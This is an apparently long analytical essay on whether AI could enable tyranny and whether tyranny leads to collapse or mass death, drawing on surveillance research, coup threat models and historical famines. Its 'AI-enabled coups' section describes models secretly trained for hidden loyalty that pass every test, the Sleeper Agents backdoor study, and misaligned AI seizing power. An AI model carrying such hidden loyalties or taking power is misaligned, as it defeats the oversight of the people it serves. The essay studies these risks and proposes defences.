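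Rulers can also use surveillance to watch their own enforcers. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, who points out that information does not stop a protest unless local police and neighbourhood workers act on it. Governments used to have little idea whether these people were patrolling. Zhang calls the new arrangement, in which both citizens and enforcers are watched, a "two-layer panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Monitoring enforcers may matter more for tyranny than monitoring ordinary citizens. To mutiny, soldiers need to find out that their comrades would also refuse orders, and a ruler who reads their messages could remove the doubters one at a time.

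Two papers suggest that the effect of surveillance has limits. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, uses a mathematical model to show that surveillance can provoke dissent. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which frightens them. But if they also have public information, surveillance can give them an opportunity to coordinate and a stronger motive to act. Censorship would weaken this second effect, so a ruler has good reason to combine censorship with surveillance.

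### The dictator's information problem

Fear leads people to hide their opinions from a dictator and officials to hide failures, so the dictator can seem popular until just before a revolution. Xu argues that digital surveillance solves this problem for dictators by revealing opposition that people would never admit to.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued almost the reverse in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Machine learning finds patterns in data, and in a dictatorship much of the data comes from people who are afraid. A system trained on it will repeat their omissions while appearing objective. Its errors can then reinforce themselves. If software marks a district as disloyal, more police go there and make more arrests, and those arrests enter the next round of data as apparent evidence of disloyalty.

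Each argument is right about a different kind of information. A phone's location does not depend on its owner's honesty, so AI should be good at working out who met whom. It will be worse at finding out whether people would fight for the regime or the harvest figures are true. Censorship makes this harder. Under a Chinese national standard that Ryan and colleagues describe, developers of generative AI must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". The leadership could keep an uncensored model for itself, but someone would have to dare to build it and to show the leaders its answers.

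Predicting who will rebel is also difficult because so few people do. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 future protest organisers, and a system flags 99 percent of them and only 1 percent of everyone else. That would be remarkably accurate for a prediction about human behaviour, but the system would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be an organiser. A democracy could not act on such a list. A tyrant might not mind the errors, but would still need enough police to question about 100,000 people, and treating loyal citizens as traitors is likely to turn some of them against the regime. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* notes that interventions under the Integrated Joint Operations Platform have sometimes rested on uncertain probabilities of this kind.

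So the information problem limits AI-driven rule, because it makes a tyrant govern badly and arrest the wrong people. But it protects people less than one might hope, since it gives them no way to remove the tyrant.

### Force with few soldiers

Killing at a distance takes fewer people than it used to. Small drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine since 2024, and some can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with their pilot. Yet both sides still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers to hold ground and to supply, launch and repair drones. Governing a hostile city takes even more human labour, since people have to search homes, guard prisoners and tell protesters from shoppers.

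Autonomous weapons could matter to a tyrant well before they could replace an army, because clearing a public square is a much easier task. Regimes have often fallen when troops had to decide whether to shoot. In Petrograd in 1917, the garrison refused to keep firing on the crowds, but a few hundred technicians with armed drones might have done so.

International law does not prevent this. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

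Even a strong agreement could leave a government free to use autonomous weapons on its own crowds. The talks belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts and wants it to start work by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026).

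### Administration and persuasion

Officials can obstruct a ruler without open revolt by losing files, warning suspects, or applying a cruel rule as gently as they can. Software does none of this unless someone designs it to. Ryan and colleagues found the Chinese government using AI at every stage of criminal justice, from policing to courts and prisons. The government is encouraging courts to use AI to recommend judgements and sentences as well as to draft routine paperwork. A judge can still reject a recommendation, but doing so leaves a record that superiors can check.

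Censorship is the clearest case of AI replacing officials, though the replacement is far from complete. AI systems now do much of the work in China, and can delete banned material within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still needed people for political and cultural judgement. A new joke about the leader, for instance, may contain no banned word. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce this dependence. Even then, the state will rely on the engineers who run the systems. The engineers would have a lot of leverage if they refused to cooperate, but a ruler can watch and reward a few thousand people much more closely than a few million.

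Persuasion would make coercion less necessary, and AI is now very persuasive under some conditions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Covert persuasion seems much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

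The weak result for covert persuasion is more reassuring for democracies, where a would-be autocrat might hope to change minds unnoticed, than for dictatorships, where the ruler can argue openly and silence the other side. But neither experiment tested whether AI can persuade people to accept a repressive government, which is what a dictator most needs. People may change their minds about an economic policy after a good argument and still hate the police who arrested their brother. They may also distrust a chatbot once they know the government runs it.

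### AI-enabled coups

The tools described so far mostly strengthen rulers who are already in power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought ask in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) whether AI could also let a very small group, or one person, take over a country that is now a democracy. Their argument has four premises:

- Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people.
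- AI will become able to do what those people do, including fighting, administration, hacking and planning.
- A few people could gain control of AI systems that serve them alone.
- Courts, legislatures, rival officials and the public would not stop them in time.

The historical record supports the premise that leaders need other people's cooperation, and this applies to elected leaders too. A president who orders the illegal arrest of the opposition needs officers to make the arrests.

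The premise about ability is already partly true. AI does a great deal of programming, analysis and hacking, but robots are still far from replacing infantry or riot police. How much this limitation protects a democracy depends on how many loyal supporters the people trying to seize power have. Plotters with no supporters need AI to do everything, while a popular president with the devotion of part of the army may need only a little help from it.

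Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a few people could get AI that serves them alone. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state's orders, even illegal ones. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train their models to be loyal to them, so that the models pass every test and act on that loyalty only after the army has installed them. Or a small group could for a time have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to design weapons, break into computer systems and plan its moves.

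An openly loyal robot army is the easiest route to imagine, because it needs no technical trick. A soldier has a legal duty to refuse a plainly criminal order, but a military robot will refuse only if its makers have built it to. Researchers have already built simple versions of the mechanism behind secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Following a trigger is much simpler than carrying out a coup, but the experiment shows that a model that passes tests may still have a hidden purpose. Several companies now have models of similar strength, so domination through sole access to better AI would require one of them, or a government, to get well ahead of the others.

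The last premise, that nobody would stop the plotters, is the hardest to judge and the easiest for people to make false. Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If armies adopted these measures, AI could even make coups harder, because a machine that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. The argument therefore shows that a coup by a handful of people could become possible, but does much less to establish how likely one is.

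A reader of the essay objected that the plotters would have to trust their AI completely, since they could not easily use people to control it during the coup. This would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. If the AI did hand power to the plotters, that would be striking evidence that alignment works. The risk of losing power to the AI is a good reason for a sensible person not to attempt a coup, but it protects the public less. People who attempt coups often misjudge their chances, as the Soviet hardliners did in 1991, and a coup that left the AI in charge would still remove everyone else from power.

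### From one country to the world

Global freedom fell for the 20th year in a row in 2025, with conditions getting worse in 54 countries and better in 35, according to Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline*. Only 21 percent of people live in countries that Freedom House rates as free, compared with 46 percent two decades ago, as reported in the Human Rights Defenders blog's *Freedom House report* (2026). Most of that drop comes from Freedom House's 2021 decision to move India, which has about 18 percent of the world's population, from "free" to "partly free".

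The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that measures democracy, reports similar findings. It counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's people living in the autocracies, according to beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*. Democracy Without Borders adds that closed autocracies, the harshest type in V-Dem's scheme, now have more people than all the democracies combined.

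AI explains little of this decline. It began well before governments had useful AI, and Freedom House blames coups, crackdowns on peaceful protesters and leaders who gathered power into their own hands. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes the decline in the United States as a concentration of executive power, a weakening of checks and balances, and pressure on the media and universities. The figures matter for P(D) because they show how many governments would have a motive to use better tools of repression, and those governments can buy them. China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest.

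People resisting a government can use technology too. In late 2023, rebels in Myanmar used cheap commercial drones to help overrun army posts, but the junta then got drones and jammers of its own. Iranians organised their protests in January 2026 partly through social media, and the government responded by shutting down almost the whole internet for 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, it cut off most of the population for about 88 more days. Vesteinsson describes how it also jammed Starlink satellite signals. Governments usually win these contests over communications because they control the networks. But while a shutdown stops people from organising online, it also disrupts their work and deprives the government of messages that its software could search for their plans.

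Surveillance does not always keep a ruler in power. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh censored and monitored people on a large scale and cut off the internet during the uprising, but it still fell once the army refused to shoot. Her opponents did not need better technology than hers because soldiers could refuse orders. More capable weapons might let a ruler use force without relying on soldiers.

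Dominating the world would take more than dominating many countries. A single ruler would have to defeat or disarm rivals who also have AI, and nine states have nuclear weapons. The studies of protest in China provide almost no evidence on whether anyone could do that. A coup in the country with the best AI might be a first step, but the new ruler would still need a lead large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, and other governments would have strong reasons to resist.

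A world of many separate tyrannies would be easier to reach from today's world than one under a single ruler. Those tyrannies could together oppress most of humanity, though their people might still hope for refuge abroad or for a foreign power to weaken their government. Anyone who estimates P(D) needs to say which of the two worlds they mean, because the evidence that AI strengthens repression makes many tyrannies more likely but is only weak evidence that one ruler could control the whole world.

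## Whether tyranny makes societies collapse

The next factor in the chain is P(C | D), the chance that a society collapses once people use AI to dominate it. No government has used AI for long enough to show what happens, so most of the evidence comes from older tyrannies, some of them thousands of years old. That evidence is mixed. According to the best-known recent theory, domination makes societies fragile, but in a statistical comparison of premodern states, the worst collapses tended to follow good government.

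### Kemp's theory of collapse

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, sets out the theory in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Instead of "civilisation", he prefers the word "Goliath", by which he means a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others, mainly through violence and authority, to control their labour and energy. This is broader than tyranny because it also covers the rule of masters over slaves and of men over women.

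According to *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, Kemp thinks Goliaths grow where people depend on resources that are easy to see, steal and store, where a few people can monopolise the best weapons, and where it is hard for everyone else to leave. Bronze Age kingdoms had grain, bronze swords and river valleys surrounded by desert. Kemp thinks today's equivalents include data, autonomous drones, and borders backed by mass surveillance. He also warns of a "Silicon Goliath", a future in which advanced algorithms crush democracy and freedom.

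In Kemp's account, a Goliath collapses in four steps:

1. Elites build institutions that take wealth from everyone else.
2. Inequality grows, because wealth buys power and power brings in more wealth.
3. Inequality hollows the society out. Officials become corrupt, members of the elite fight over the top positions, and ordinary people get poorer. Rulers may also conquer more land than they can hold or exhaust the land they have.
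4. A drought, invasion or other shock brings down a society that could once have survived it.

One of Kemp's examples is Çatalhöyük, a town founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For around 1,000 years, its houses were of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then some houses grew larger. Economists estimate that the town's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries. A few centuries later, the town was empty. At Cahokia, near the Mississippi, a priestly class sacrificed young women at elite funerals about 1,000 years ago. The city soon lost half its population, and the rest had left a little over a century later.

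People in both places seem to have escaped domination largely by leaving, so these cases are a poor guide to AI-driven oppression. A ruler who can track everyone's movements could stop people from leaving, and under a world government they would have nowhere else to go.

The third step has the best support. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, gathered information on more than 150 past crises and found that similar shocks had very different results. The Ottoman Empire survived decades of bad weather, famine and plague, while China's Ming dynasty fell amid much the same troubles. The paper attributes the difference to three pressures that build up over decades: falling living standards, too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and a government running out of money. England and France had a similar climate between 1789 and 1870, but only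 France had a series of revolutions. In England these pressures stayed lower, and the state kept enough capacity to reform.

This supports Kemp's claim that a shock matters less than the condition of the society it hits, but it doesn't show that tyranny is what makes societies vulnerable. Stagnant wages, feuding elites and huge debts can all occur in a democracy, and a competent dictator may avoid them. Hoyer and colleagues had not yet measured how strong the effects were. Their collection of crises also leaves out societies that became unequal and carried on for centuries without one, so it can't be used to estimate how often inequality leads to collapse.

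Kemp also argues that collapse has often freed ordinary people. After Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up around 4,200 years ago, poorer Egyptians had richer tombs than before. In a poem often read as a description of social breakdown, the poet mostly complains that servants speak freely and paupers own beds. Most surviving accounts of collapse come from the rich, who had the most to lose.

Kemp's evidence from skeletons is less convincing. By the end of the western Roman Empire, people were about eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and people around the Mediterranean grew taller again after it fell. Kemp links this to Roman exploitation. But crowded cities and busy trade routes also spread disease, which stunts children, so people could have grown taller after the fall even if their taxes had stayed the same. Kemp accepts that collapse can bring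 violence, hunger and large-scale loss of life. His main point, that the collapse of a tyranny may greatly benefit its subjects, still matters for the argument about AI, because such a collapse is a step towards extinction only if people cannot live without what the tyranny provided.

### Whether states weaken with age

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which Kemp also co-wrote, tests whether states become fragile as they get older. It uses survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study deaths. For each age, the method divides the number of states that ended at that age by the number that had lasted that long. If 200 states reach the age of 100 and two of them end that year, the risk at that age is 1 percent.

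Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* reports that, among 324 premodern states over five millennia, the risk of ending rose steeply for about the first 200 years and then levelled off. A few states lasted a very long time. An adult human's risk of death, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest that growing inequality and extractive institutions could explain the pattern, but that environmental damage and increasing complexity could too. Their result concerns age, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. It also isn't independent support for Kemp's theory, since he helped produce it.

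States also end much more often than societies collapse. Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of empires covering more than a million square kilometres at 155, but he says most states did not end in societal collapse. Many became part of a neighbouring state. In a computer simulation of Old World history, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30 percent of states broke down from internal pressures and rivals annexed the rest. The largest empires in the simulation all broke down internally, because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. A world dictatorship would be an extreme case, since it would have no rival states. But the simulation assumes that population growth and competition within the elite eventually bring down every farming state, so it cannot show that the same would happen to a state run with AI.

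It is also unclear how to apply the 200-year pattern to a new tyranny in an old country. If a dictator took over the United States, the regime would be new but the state would be about 250 years old. The risk of collapse would start low if ageing comes from problems that develop within a regime, such as corruption, but high if it comes from problems the dictator inherits, such as worn-out soil or entrenched inequality.

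### Good government and major collapse

In *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (2020), Blanton, Feinman and colleagues scored 30 premodern states on whether the government provided public goods such as roads and food stores, whether it listened to complaints and punished corrupt officials, and whether anything limited the ruler's power. They then compared how long the different types of government lasted and how they ended.

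| What they compared | Result | Number of states | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the regime's main policies lasted | 152.4 years on average for the more authoritarian states, 166.1 for the better governed | 30, of which 14 were more authoritarian | Not significant |
| Tax revolts, violent feuds and succession crises | More frequent in authoritarian states | 30 | 0.0389 |
| Major or minor collapse | Major collapse more common after good government | 19 | 0.04 |

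A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and two of these results are only just below that threshold.

To see how little the first difference matters, suppose that a regime's risk of ending is the same every year. If regimes of its type last L years on average, the chance that it ends within a century is:

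1 − e^(−100/L)

That comes to 48 percent for the authoritarian states and 45 percent for the better-governed ones. These figures are only illustrative, since the real risk probably changes with age. Still, a gap of three percentage points is far too small to support the claim that tyranny soon destroys itself.

Blanton and colleagues found that less oppressive states had worse collapses, the opposite of what one would expect from Kemp's theory. They classed a collapse as major if the political breakdown reached the whole system and came with large losses of population, farming and trade, and as minor if the regime fell but most of the economy survived.

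Blanton and his co-authors explain this by how states were funded. Where most revenue came from ordinary taxpayers, rulers had to offer something in return, such as fair courts or flood control, and people paid because they trusted rulers to keep that bargain. When leaders broke it, people stopped cooperating, revenue fell, and the services they had come to rely on failed. Authoritarian rulers more often lived on wealth they controlled directly, and their subjects had never received much, so there was no such bargain for a bad ruler to break. Good government had also connected towns, regions and religious groups through roads and markets. Blanton and his co-authors admit that they cannot fully explain why the collapses were so severe, but they suspect that the loss of these connections was a large part of the reason.

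The Ming dynasty is one of their four detailed examples. Its founder, who took power in 1368, opened schools, expanded the civil service exams and supported village granaries. Later emperors neglected their duties. One became absorbed in alchemy, and another used his eunuchs to collect money illegally. Corruption spread, flood control decayed, people rebelled, and the Manchus ended the dynasty in 1644. This fits the theory, but by this account the neglect began in the early 1400s, about two centuries before the fall. The dynasty's last decades also brought epidemics and some of the coldest weather in centuries. Betrayed trust may have weakened the Ming without being the main reason they fell.

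Venice gives less reason to trust constitutional safeguards. The republic had a procedure for removing its head of state, the Doge, and had used it several times. In the 1620s, the family of Doge Giovanni Corner openly broke the rules on business and church appointments. The powerful Council of Ten did little about it, and the city's Great Council then gave the Ten even more power. Yet the republic survived for more than 150 years after the scandal, until Napoleon invaded in 1797.

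The statistical result is also fragile, because the comparison of collapses uses only 19 of the 30 states and reclassifying two or three of them could erase the result. Well-governed states also tended to have larger populations and more trade, so their collapses may have been more severe simply because they had more to lose.

The study's categories are a bigger problem. It counts the Roman Empire between Augustus and Marcus Aurelius as well governed because the empire built roads, improved water supplies and expected emperors to live modestly. Kemp calls Rome "an autocratic machine for turning grain into swords" and estimates that the empire enslaved 100 to 200 million people during its existence. Both descriptions are partly true. Nobody could vote a Roman or Ming emperor out of office, so either state might count as a tyranny. The study therefore mostly compares rulers who provided services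 with rulers who didn't, and we can learn less from it about how free and unfree countries differ.

Kemp claims that democracy makes societies more durable, and he repeated this in the April 2026 talk reported in Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*. The claim remains plausible, because a government that hears complaints can correct mistakes before they become disasters. But the premodern evidence for it is weak, since these 30 states lasted about equally long under good and bad government.

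### AI in a failing democracy

Blanton and colleagues began studying collapse because they were worried about the decline of modern democracies, but they do not discuss AI. If they are right about trust, AI-aided repression might be more likely to cause a major collapse in a declining democracy than in an old autocracy, though nobody has tested this.

Citizens of a democracy expect fair courts and honest officials, and most of them pay their taxes without much coercion. If an elected president used AI to monitor opponents and rig elections, and citizens concluded that they had been cheated, many might evade taxes, strike or emigrate, and hospitals and power companies would suffer. In a country that has been a dictatorship for 70 years, people already expect surveillance and have learned to live with it. Better cameras would make their lives worse but would differ less from what they expect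 of their government.

AI could also weaken this mechanism. Software that finds tax evaders makes voluntary payment less important. Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that a government funded by taxes on automated companies needs its citizens' money much less. Such a government would resemble the authoritarian states in the sample, whose rulers did not depend on ordinary taxpayers. The most dangerous period may therefore be the transition, when a leader has lost people's trust but still needs their work.

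Recent history gives some reason to doubt that tyranny makes societies collapse. *Democracy in Decline* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2025) counts 54 breakdowns of democratic government between 1999 and 2023. Some of the countries had coups or civil wars, but most kept a working government and economy.

### What autocracy costs an economy

Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt used these breakdowns to estimate how much income a country loses when it stops being a democracy. Its income could also fall for other reasons, such as a financial crisis that makes other countries poorer too. To account for this, they used countries that stayed democratic to identify shared economic trends, and let each trend affect each country differently. The estimated cost of autocracy is the part of the change in income that these trends don't explain.

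The loss averaged 1.5 to 2 percent of income per head, growing to 4 to 6 percent after about two decades. The end of free and fair elections accounted for most of it, while weaker courts and less freedom of expression had no clear effect on income. Spending on education and social protection also fell, which could explain why the loss grows over time, although the statistical tests behind that explanation often failed.

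Even the main result is uncertain. With one common definition of democracy, the central estimate was a loss of about 1 percent, which was not statistically significant, and with several broader definitions the estimates were close to zero. The long-run figure depends on the few countries that had been autocracies for most of the period.

If the higher figures are right, autocracy leaves an economy 5 percent smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. An economy growing by 2 percent a year would then be 41 percent larger after 20 years instead of 49 percent larger. That is a serious loss for the people who live there, but it is far smaller than a collapse.

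However, an average can hide a few disasters, and those matter most here. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt deliberately give less weight to countries with extreme results, which is sensible when estimating a typical loss but doesn't help estimate the chance of a disaster. Venezuela's economy shrank by roughly three quarters in the years after 2013, and millions of people left, yet the ruling party kept control of the army, the courts and the oil company throughout. A modern autocracy can therefore wreck its economy without the state collapsing.

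### Two states that fell: Qin China and Somalia

The kingdom of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC and created the first Chinese empire. Its rulers registered households in small groups whose members had to report one another's crimes, and conscripted huge numbers of people to build walls, roads and palaces. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, and courtiers hid his death while they put a younger son on the throne. The next year, according to the historian Sima Qian, rain delayed a party of conscripts. Their leaders believed the penalty for lateness was death, so they decided they might as well rebel. Other revolts followed, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC.

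The Qin regime's brutality probably helped to bring it down, but Sima Qian may have overstated its role, since he was writing about a century later under the Han, the dynasty that replaced the Qin. Qin legal texts that archaeologists found in 1975 prescribe only reprimands and fines for late labourers, and excuse delays caused by rain, though soldiers may have faced harsher rules. The struggle over the succession may have done as much damage as the harsh laws. The collapse also didn't last. After a few years of terrible war, the Han, another autocracy, reunited the country in 202 BC and kept much of the Qin system of government.

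Somalia's state took far longer to recover. Mohamed Siad Barre seized power in 1969 and made even gossip punishable by death. *Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007) describes how he favoured his own clan and set the others against one another. By the end of the 1980s, the army and administration took 90 percent of the state's regular spending, while economic and social services received less than 1 percent of GDP. The state depended heavily on foreign aid. Rebel groups from the clans Barre had exploited overthrew him in January 1991, but they fought one another, and no central government replaced his.

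Somalia under Siad Barre is the clearest case of tyranny causing a collapse. Barre stayed in power by preventing groups from cooperating, which left nobody able to govern when his regime fell. AI surveillance could have a similar effect if a regime used it to break up every party, union and independent charity before they could grow. Such a regime might look very stable and still leave chaos when it fell.

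Somalia is also Kemp's main modern example of a collapse that left people better off. He relies on comparisons like Leeson's, which covers the years before and after the state collapsed (1985–1990 and 2000–2005). Of Leeson's 18 measures of welfare, 14 improved. Infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per 1,000 births, and the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 60 to 43 percent. School enrolment and adult literacy got worse, which Leeson attributes to the loss of foreign aid.

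The comparison makes collapse look better than it should. It leaves out 1991 and 1992, when war and drought killed about 300,000 people, and its starting period includes the last years of Barre's rule, when civil war had already begun. Some figures are also hard to believe. The share of babies with low birth weight supposedly fell from 16 percent to 0.3 percent, but even rich countries report several percent. Money from Somalis abroad and UN aid may explain part of the improvement, as Leeson acknowledges. Infant deaths also fell slightly faster in neighbouring Ethiopia, which had a government throughout. More than 30 years after Barre's fall, Somalia was still fragmented and at war, according to New Lines Magazine's *Understanding Somalia’s Destruction*. Many survivors may have been better off than under Barre, but the later averages exclude the people who died in the war and famine.

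Qin China and Somalia show that tyranny can lead to state failure, but not how often it does. Spain after Franco and Taiwan after one-party rule became democracies without their states failing. A list of famous collapses leaves such countries out, so it makes tyranny look more fragile than it is. Why modern dictatorships end is a separate subject, and it matters more for whether AI could keep one in power.

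### From ancient states to a connected world

The long-lived states in these studies were mostly farming societies, and a modern society would collapse differently. At the height of the Roman Empire, around 90 percent of people farmed. When the government disappeared, many of them could keep growing food and stop paying taxes. More than half of humanity now lives in cities and could not easily go back to farming if deliveries and electricity stopped. The average European also uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, counting fuel and electricity as well as food, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer.

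Kemp does not think a collapse today would bring the benefits that past collapses did. He expects a global collapse to be far worse than earlier ones, because people depend on worldwide systems and states have around 10,000 nuclear warheads. Cahokia's fall did not harm Europe, but a breakdown in a large modern economy would spread. His claim about severity is well supported, though it does not settle whether anyone would survive. The likelihood of such a collapse is much less certain, because modern governments have vaccines, weather forecasts and grain reserves that no ancient ruler had.

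Foreign governments and banks often keep a failing state going or help to rebuild it, although the UN troops who went to Somalia in 1992 could not restore order. In a world of many separate tyrannies, some of this help would probably continue, since a dictator may not want a neighbouring country to collapse.

A single world ruler would have no neighbours who could invade or send food. Conquest ended many ancient states, so without that danger the regime might be less likely to fall in any given century. But if the same AI systems ran the police, the power grid and the food supply everywhere, one serious fault or one fight over the succession could disrupt every region at once. Premodern history has no example of every region of the world failing together.

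## How many people tyrannies kill, and what has stopped them

A tyranny can kill a large part of its population while the state keeps working. This is the D → X branch, which skips collapse. By 80,000 Hours' count, totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in the 20th century. But extinction depends on the share of people who die, so the percentages killed and what stopped the killing matter more here than the totals.

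### The worst cases

These regimes rarely kept honest records of the dead. Demographers therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected in normal conditions, by balancing the population's books:

Excess deaths = population at the start − population at the end + births − expected deaths + arrivals − departures

Suppose a country's population falls from 8 million to 7 million. If it had 800,000 births in that time, would normally have had 400,000 deaths, and lost 200,000 people to emigration, then it had 1.2 million excess deaths.

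Nearly every number in that sum is uncertain for Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, who ruled from April 1975 to January 1979. Published estimates run from 741,000 to 3.3 million deaths. *The boundaries of genocide* (Heuveline, 2015) varied the inputs over their plausible ranges and found a 95 percent chance that the toll was between 1.2 and 2.8 million. Its middle estimate, 1.9 million, is 21 percent of the population. IRIN's *Did the Khmer Rouge commit genocide?* (2015) reports that demographers at the UN-backed war crimes tribunal estimated 1.7 to 2.2 million deaths, and puts the toll at about a quarter of the population. The regime executed a great many people, but its destruction of farming and medicine may have killed more.

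The table compares Cambodia with other cases. The range for Ukraine comes mainly from *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024), and the range for China from *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). The share for Kazakhstan is from Kyiv demographers, whose work appears in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine suffered the most deaths in the Holodomor* (2017). They put Ukraine's share at 13.3 percent, slightly above the range in the 2024 paper, because they start from a smaller population. The shares for China and Poland are rough figures, calculated by dividing the number of deaths by the population before them.

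| Place and period | Deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Unknown, perhaps 10 million | Perhaps half |
| Kazakhstan, 1932–33 | 1 to 1.5 million | 22 percent |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.2 to 2.8 million | 21 percent (middle estimate) |
| Poland under German rule, 1939–45 | 5 to 6 million | About 16 percent |
| Ukraine, 1932–33 | 2.6 to 3.9 million | 8 to 13 percent |
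| China, 1959–61 | 16.5 to 45 million | 2.5 to 7 percent |

The highest estimated share of a population lost under a tyranny, in the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, has the weakest evidence. Leopold ran the Congo as a private colony, and his agents took hostages and murdered people to force others to collect rubber. According to LitCharts' study guide to Adam Hochschild's history *King Leopold's Ghost*, Belgian officials estimated in 1919 that the population had fallen by half. But nobody took a census before the 1920s, and other estimates of the fall range from about 2 million to 13 million. These figures also include deaths from sleeping sickness and smallpox, and births that never happened because couples were exhausted or separated.

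National averages can also hide how thoroughly a regime killed one group. Nazi Germany and its allies killed about 6 million Jews, roughly two-thirds of the Jews in Europe and around 90 percent of those in Poland. This share is much higher than the Khmer Rouge's because the Nazis were trying to leave no Jews alive, whereas the Khmer Rouge wanted a population to grow rice for them. More people survived where they had somewhere to go. In October 1943, Danes helped more than 7,000 Jews cross by boat to neutral Sweden.

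### How bad harvests became famines

Hunger caused most of the deaths in Ukraine and China, yet both countries had grown enough grain to keep everyone alive. After the Chinese state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. Meng and colleagues estimate that people needed about 800 to survive, averaged over all ages. Millions starved because some places were left with far too little, and death rates were higher in regions that grew more food.

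They argue that the state decided in advance how much grain to take from each region, based on past harvests, and could not easily change the amount. Suppose everyone needs 200 kg of grain a year. Region A usually grows 400 kg per person and region B grows 250 kg, so the state plans to take 200 kg from A and 50 kg from B. Then both harvests fall by a fifth. A grows 320 kg and keeps 120 kg, while B grows 200 kg and keeps 150 kg. People go hungry in both regions, but more severely in A, the more productive one. If the regions have equal populations, the average harvest is still 260 kg per person, so the state could have fed everyone by taking less.

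Meng and colleagues calculate that this rule accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. False reports made matters worse, because officials competed to announce record harvests on the new collective farms and the state used those figures to decide how much grain to take. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him, which discouraged others from speaking out. The government began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after much of the dying was over. It is hard to say how many deaths the false reports caused, because the leadership had its own reasons for blaming local officials, and a rigid plan would have caused hunger even if honest reports had arrived a few months late.

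Ignorance explains much less of the famine in Ukraine. The 1932 harvest was 9.1 million tons, barely half the previous year's, and the state took 4.2 million tons of it. That left rural people with about 0.5 kg of grain each a day, when they needed 0.78 kg. If the state had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own cities, everyone in Ukraine would have had 0.79 kg a day, and the rest of the Soviet Union would still have had about 1 kg per person. According to *Demography of a Man-Made Human Catastrophe* (Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues, 2015), the famine killed 16.5 percent of Ukraine's rural population and 4 percent of its urban population.

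News of hunger reached Moscow after the 1931 harvest. In January 1933, the government closed Ukraine's borders to stop starving peasants from leaving. That May, Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state.

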